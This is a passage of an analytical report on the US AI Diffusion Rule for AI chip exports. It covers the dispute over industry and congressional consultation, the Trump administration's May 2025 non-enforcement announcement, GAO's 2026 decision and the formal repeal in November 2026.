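Carnegie also wanted to drop the 7 percent limit. It thought the security requirements and the 25 percent limit on all middle-tier countries combined gave enough protection, so companies could decide where to build within that total.

Carnegie argued for keeping tiers because controls on only some countries can push smuggling into others. After Washington restricted chip sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and new controls there might push it on to India or Latin America. The alternative was to negotiate with each government separately, but Carnegie doubted that the State and Commerce departments had enough staff for dozens of deals and thousands of license decisions.

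The proposal would have met the EU's objection almost completely, but it would still have left about 130 countries in the middle tier, including nearly all of Africa and Latin America. Carnegie also wanted a stricter rule than Raimondo's for small orders. It proposed cutting the license-free amount from 1,700 H100s to about 300, then doubling it each year for three years. Its reasons were that research and small businesses rarely needed 1,700 and that a buyer could multiply its allowance through shell companies. A Brazilian company ordering 1,000 H100s would have needed a license instead of the certificate that Raimondo's rule required.

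## Consultation, the handover to Trump and the end of enforcement

Raimondo's third claim was that Commerce had consulted American companies and members of Congress before publishing the rule. She told reporters that the department had "taken pains" to do so, according to Export Compliance Daily. She admitted that "this is very hard, and no rule is perfect", but said that the public would have 120 days to comment and that the next administration could then make changes. Sullivan added that government agencies had met repeatedly over eight months to write the rule and had considered input from the private sector each time.

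Industry gave almost the opposite account. In NVIDIA's statement, Finkle complained that the administration had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". A week before the release, Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, on Oracle's website, "There was no consultation or comment period." John Neuffer of the Semiconductor Industry Association was more measured, objecting in a statement (SIA, 2025) that the administration had rushed the rule out "without any meaningful input from industry".

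### What companies knew before the release

Both sides could be partly right, because officials can listen to companies without showing them a draft. A cloud provider can tell officials how many chips its data centers need and where it plans to build. But until it sees the text, it cannot point out that a particular percentage would stop one of its projects or that a definition is unclear.

Officials probably did listen. Sullivan was fairly specific about the eight months of meetings. Six trade associations protested to President Biden on January 13 in NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), but also mentioned that several of them had worked with his administration on AI and advanced computing. Still, the main accounts of the call don't name any company that officials consulted. Gibson Dunn attributes the rule to "a broad interagency process", which means only that government departments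 consulted one another.

There is much less evidence that officials showed companies the text. Five trade groups wrote to the White House on December 20, 2024, in response to "reports" of a coming rule, and began their description of its caps with "As we understand it" (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). The six associations wrote that they had learned of the plans only in December. BIS never published a proposed version, and it scheduled its public briefing for January 15, two days after the rule took effect (BIS, 2025).

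Oracle had seen a draft, or at least a detailed account of one. Glueck described 20 favored countries and a 60-day delay, but the published rule had 18 countries and a 120-day delay. He also thought that country caps would apply to the exception for small orders, making it "almost meaningless". The published rule gave the exception a separate limit for each buyer, so either BIS changed the provision or he misread it. He and Finkle both wrote that the rule was more than 200 pages long, but the published document had 168. Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* infers that neither man had seen the exact final version.

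Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told the same outlet that, as he understood it, officials had extended the comment period because of industry's concerns. Companies therefore had some influence on the rule in its last weeks, but they seem to have gained it by protesting against a draft that BIS had not published. Raimondo could fairly have said that her department had heard industry's views, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that it had "taken pains" to consult.

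### Congress and the usual procedure

Members of Congress also disagreed about whether the administration had consulted them. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, wrote to Biden on December 19 to complain that the administration had consulted neither Congress nor the companies affected, according to *Senators urge Biden to reconsider AI chip export limit* (2024). They also asked him to let companies review the restrictions first, according to Grant in *Cantwell, Cruz*. Cruz wrote on X on January 9 that the administration had drafted the rule "in secrecy without input from Congress or American companies", as Daily Caller News Foundation's *Biden-Harris Admin Imposes New Export Controls On AI Chips* reports.

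The Republican and the Democrat who lead the House committee on China, by contrast, supported the coming framework by name and recommended strict conditions in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025), sent on January 2. They clearly knew about the framework, but by then Oracle and the trade groups did too. Two other committees, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, are mainly responsible for export controls, so neither letter shows whether Commerce had consulted the members who oversee BIS.

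The five trade associations also complained about procedure. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before they issue a final one. The associations understood that BIS had classed this rule as "not economically significant", which lowered the requirements for public participation. If they were right, the classification is hard to defend, since the threshold for economic significance was $200 million and a single country's cap was worth about $1.5 billion in chips.

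However, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely exempts BIS from having to publish a proposal first. The six associations called the rush an "unprecedented abandonment" of regulatory norms, but in the same letter they complained about another interim final rule, on semiconductors, that BIS had published on December 5 with immediate effect. The chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 were also interim final rules. The AI Diffusion Rule was unusual in its scale and its date, a week before a change of president.

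The risk of stockpiling also gave BIS a practical reason not to publish a proposal, but BIS could still have shown some companies a draft in confidence.

### What Trump's team inherited

The AI Diffusion Rule was already law when Trump took office on January 20. His administration could have let a proposed rule lapse by doing nothing, but companies would have to comply with this rule's main restrictions from May 15 unless BIS issued another rule to remove it. The Washington Times wrote that Biden's team wanted to force its successors to work from his blueprint. The six associations complained that the new administration would have to deal with "any complications, problems, or outright mistakes" in rules it had not helped to write.

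The 120-day delay also gave the new administration time to decide what to do with the rule. Raimondo said she hoped it would take "full advantage of those 120 days" to hear from experts, companies and partner countries, and she fully expected that it "may make changes as a result of that input". Sullivan similarly expected officials to adjust the controls as technology developed. Officials on the call would not say whether they had discussed the rule with Trump's team.

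Raimondo called the comment period "extraordinary", according to Defense One, but this was an exaggeration. The Washington Times cites the Office of the Federal Register as saying that comment periods on proposed rules often last one to two months, and can last six months or more for complex rules. A comment period on a finished rule also does not make up for a lack of consultation before it. Most of the officials who designed the country caps would have left office before anyone had to answer the comments.

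The rule's opponents still welcomed the delay. "That's why thank heavens for the 120 days," Nvidia's Tim Teter said in Axios' *What's next for global AI export controls* (2025), explaining that the company would have to get the Trump administration to look at the rule. The docket BIS (2025) opened for comments showed only 67 in mid-May, few for a rule that affected most of the world. The largest companies could also make their case directly to the new administration.

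### The announcement of May 13, 2025

In April 2025 seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, asked Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before May 15. In their letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), they called the measure a "rushed midnight rule" and wrongly wrote that only the 18 top-tier countries would have access to American technology. Middle-tier countries could still buy chips up to their caps.

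The senators had a stronger case when they warned of stalled investments, because a company planning a data center in Poland in April could not know whether the caps would apply in May. House members also objected to the caps, telling Lutnick in a letter published by the Office of Rep. McCormick that they left little flexibility. Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was a prominent critic of the rule inside the White House.

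In early May, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nvidia welcomed the plan on May 7. At a Senate hearing the next day, Cruz said Biden's plan "would have handed over key markets to China", MeriTalk reported.

The official announcement followed on May 13, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule. BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and harmed relations with dozens of countries. Kessler called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

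Kessler also promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it "out of the hands of our adversaries". Raimondo had described the aim of her rule in almost the same words. Kessler did not dispute her account of the danger, and BIS gave no figures to show that the rule would have done more harm than good.

BIS announced the end of the rule with two days left in the comment period, and did not mention the comments it had received. Raimondo had correctly predicted that her successors might change the rule, but she had hoped the consultation would guide them.

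BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. The first warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that this document applied General Prohibition 10, which forbids companies to deal in goods they know were supplied in violation of the export rules. The second warned of the consequences of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models. It relied on what Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) calls catch-all controls, which can require a license based on how the buyer intends to use a product. The third told companies how to protect their supply chains against diversion.

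Together these documents addressed smuggling and remote access, the two routes Sullivan had named in January. But they set no limit on the number of chips a country could buy, and they relied on sellers to investigate their own customers.

### An announcement without a repeal

A press release cannot remove a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS wrote on May 13 that it planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission", with a replacement to come later. The web version of the release referred to a rescission that Commerce had "announced", while a PDF dated a day earlier referred to one it had "initiated". According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda showed that BIS intended to rescind only "portions" of what the framework had changed.

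Nine months later, on February 26, 2026, BIS submitted a replacement, "AI Action Plan Implementation," to the White House office that reviews regulations. The draft had no tiers like Biden's. The administration considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before they could receive 200,000 chips or more, according to a document seen by Reuters and described in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026). If the chips were H100s, 200,000 would be four times the Biden rule's ordinary cap for a middle-tier country.

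The Commerce Department promised on March 5 that its new rules would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. People familiar with the draft rules told Reuters that they also seemed quite burdensome. The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security. That is plausible, because a government that wants both to sell more chips and to keep them from China has to decide how many to sell to countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries.

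### The Government Accountability Office's decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned whether Commerce could set the rule aside in this way. She asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, whether the May 13 announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

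On May 12, 2026, GAO held in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (decision B-337935) that the policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered, concerned future conduct and carried out a change of policy. Commerce should therefore have submitted the policy to Congress before it took effect.

Commerce had argued that the announcement was not final because it was only a first step toward a new regulation. It relied on a test that a federal appeals court uses to decide when a private party can sue an agency. GAO answered that the test has no bearing on Congress's power to review rules. It also pointed out that the order to enforcement officers was not a draft and that Commerce had not asked for comments on it.

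Commerce also argued that agencies may decide how to use their enforcement staff. GAO accepts this when the underlying duties stay the same. In 2018, for example, it found that a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally was not a rule under the act, because illegal entry was already a crime. But in this case Commerce had suspended a whole set of license requirements and exceptions. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to argue that the decision affected only its own staff.

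GAO agreed with Commerce that there was no final action for Congress to review, because the department had not yet taken the steps needed to carry out its planned repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. For the same reason, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year after Commerce announced the plan.

GAO's decision did not oblige BIS to start enforcing the rule. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18, which under Senate practice can make a vote of disapproval possible. But a resolution to overturn the non-enforcement policy would have needed Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, so it had little chance of becoming law.

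The decision left exporters with a small legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A later administration could in theory pursue a company that shipped chips in 2025 without the required license, although the company could reply that it had relied on BIS's announcement.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad and the formal repeal

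The unfinished repeal also raised doubts about sales to Chinese companies outside China. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). This had been the rule since October 2023. The doubts probably arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had incorporated the older requirement into a worldwide one, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

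Tech Times suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months. That looks too long, since BIS had stopped enforcing the rule only about a year earlier. Trump administration officials denied that there had ever been a gap, and even if there was one, it would not show that anyone had used it.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). It did so through another interim final rule, in force since November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores the earlier license requirements for higher-risk groups of countries. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but exempts buyers there that are headquartered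 in the United States if the seller reports the transaction.

The same rule requires licenses for chips going to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement covers much more remote access than the AI Diffusion Rule did, because it is not limited to training the largest models. BIS (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text.

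Most buyers in Poland and Mexico are therefore free of the license requirement again, but a Brazilian company now needs a license even for small orders unless another exception applies. The Trump administration also gave companies much less notice than Raimondo had. BIS filed the text for public inspection on November 16, three days before it took effect. Morrison Foerster notes that some of the changes were unexpected.
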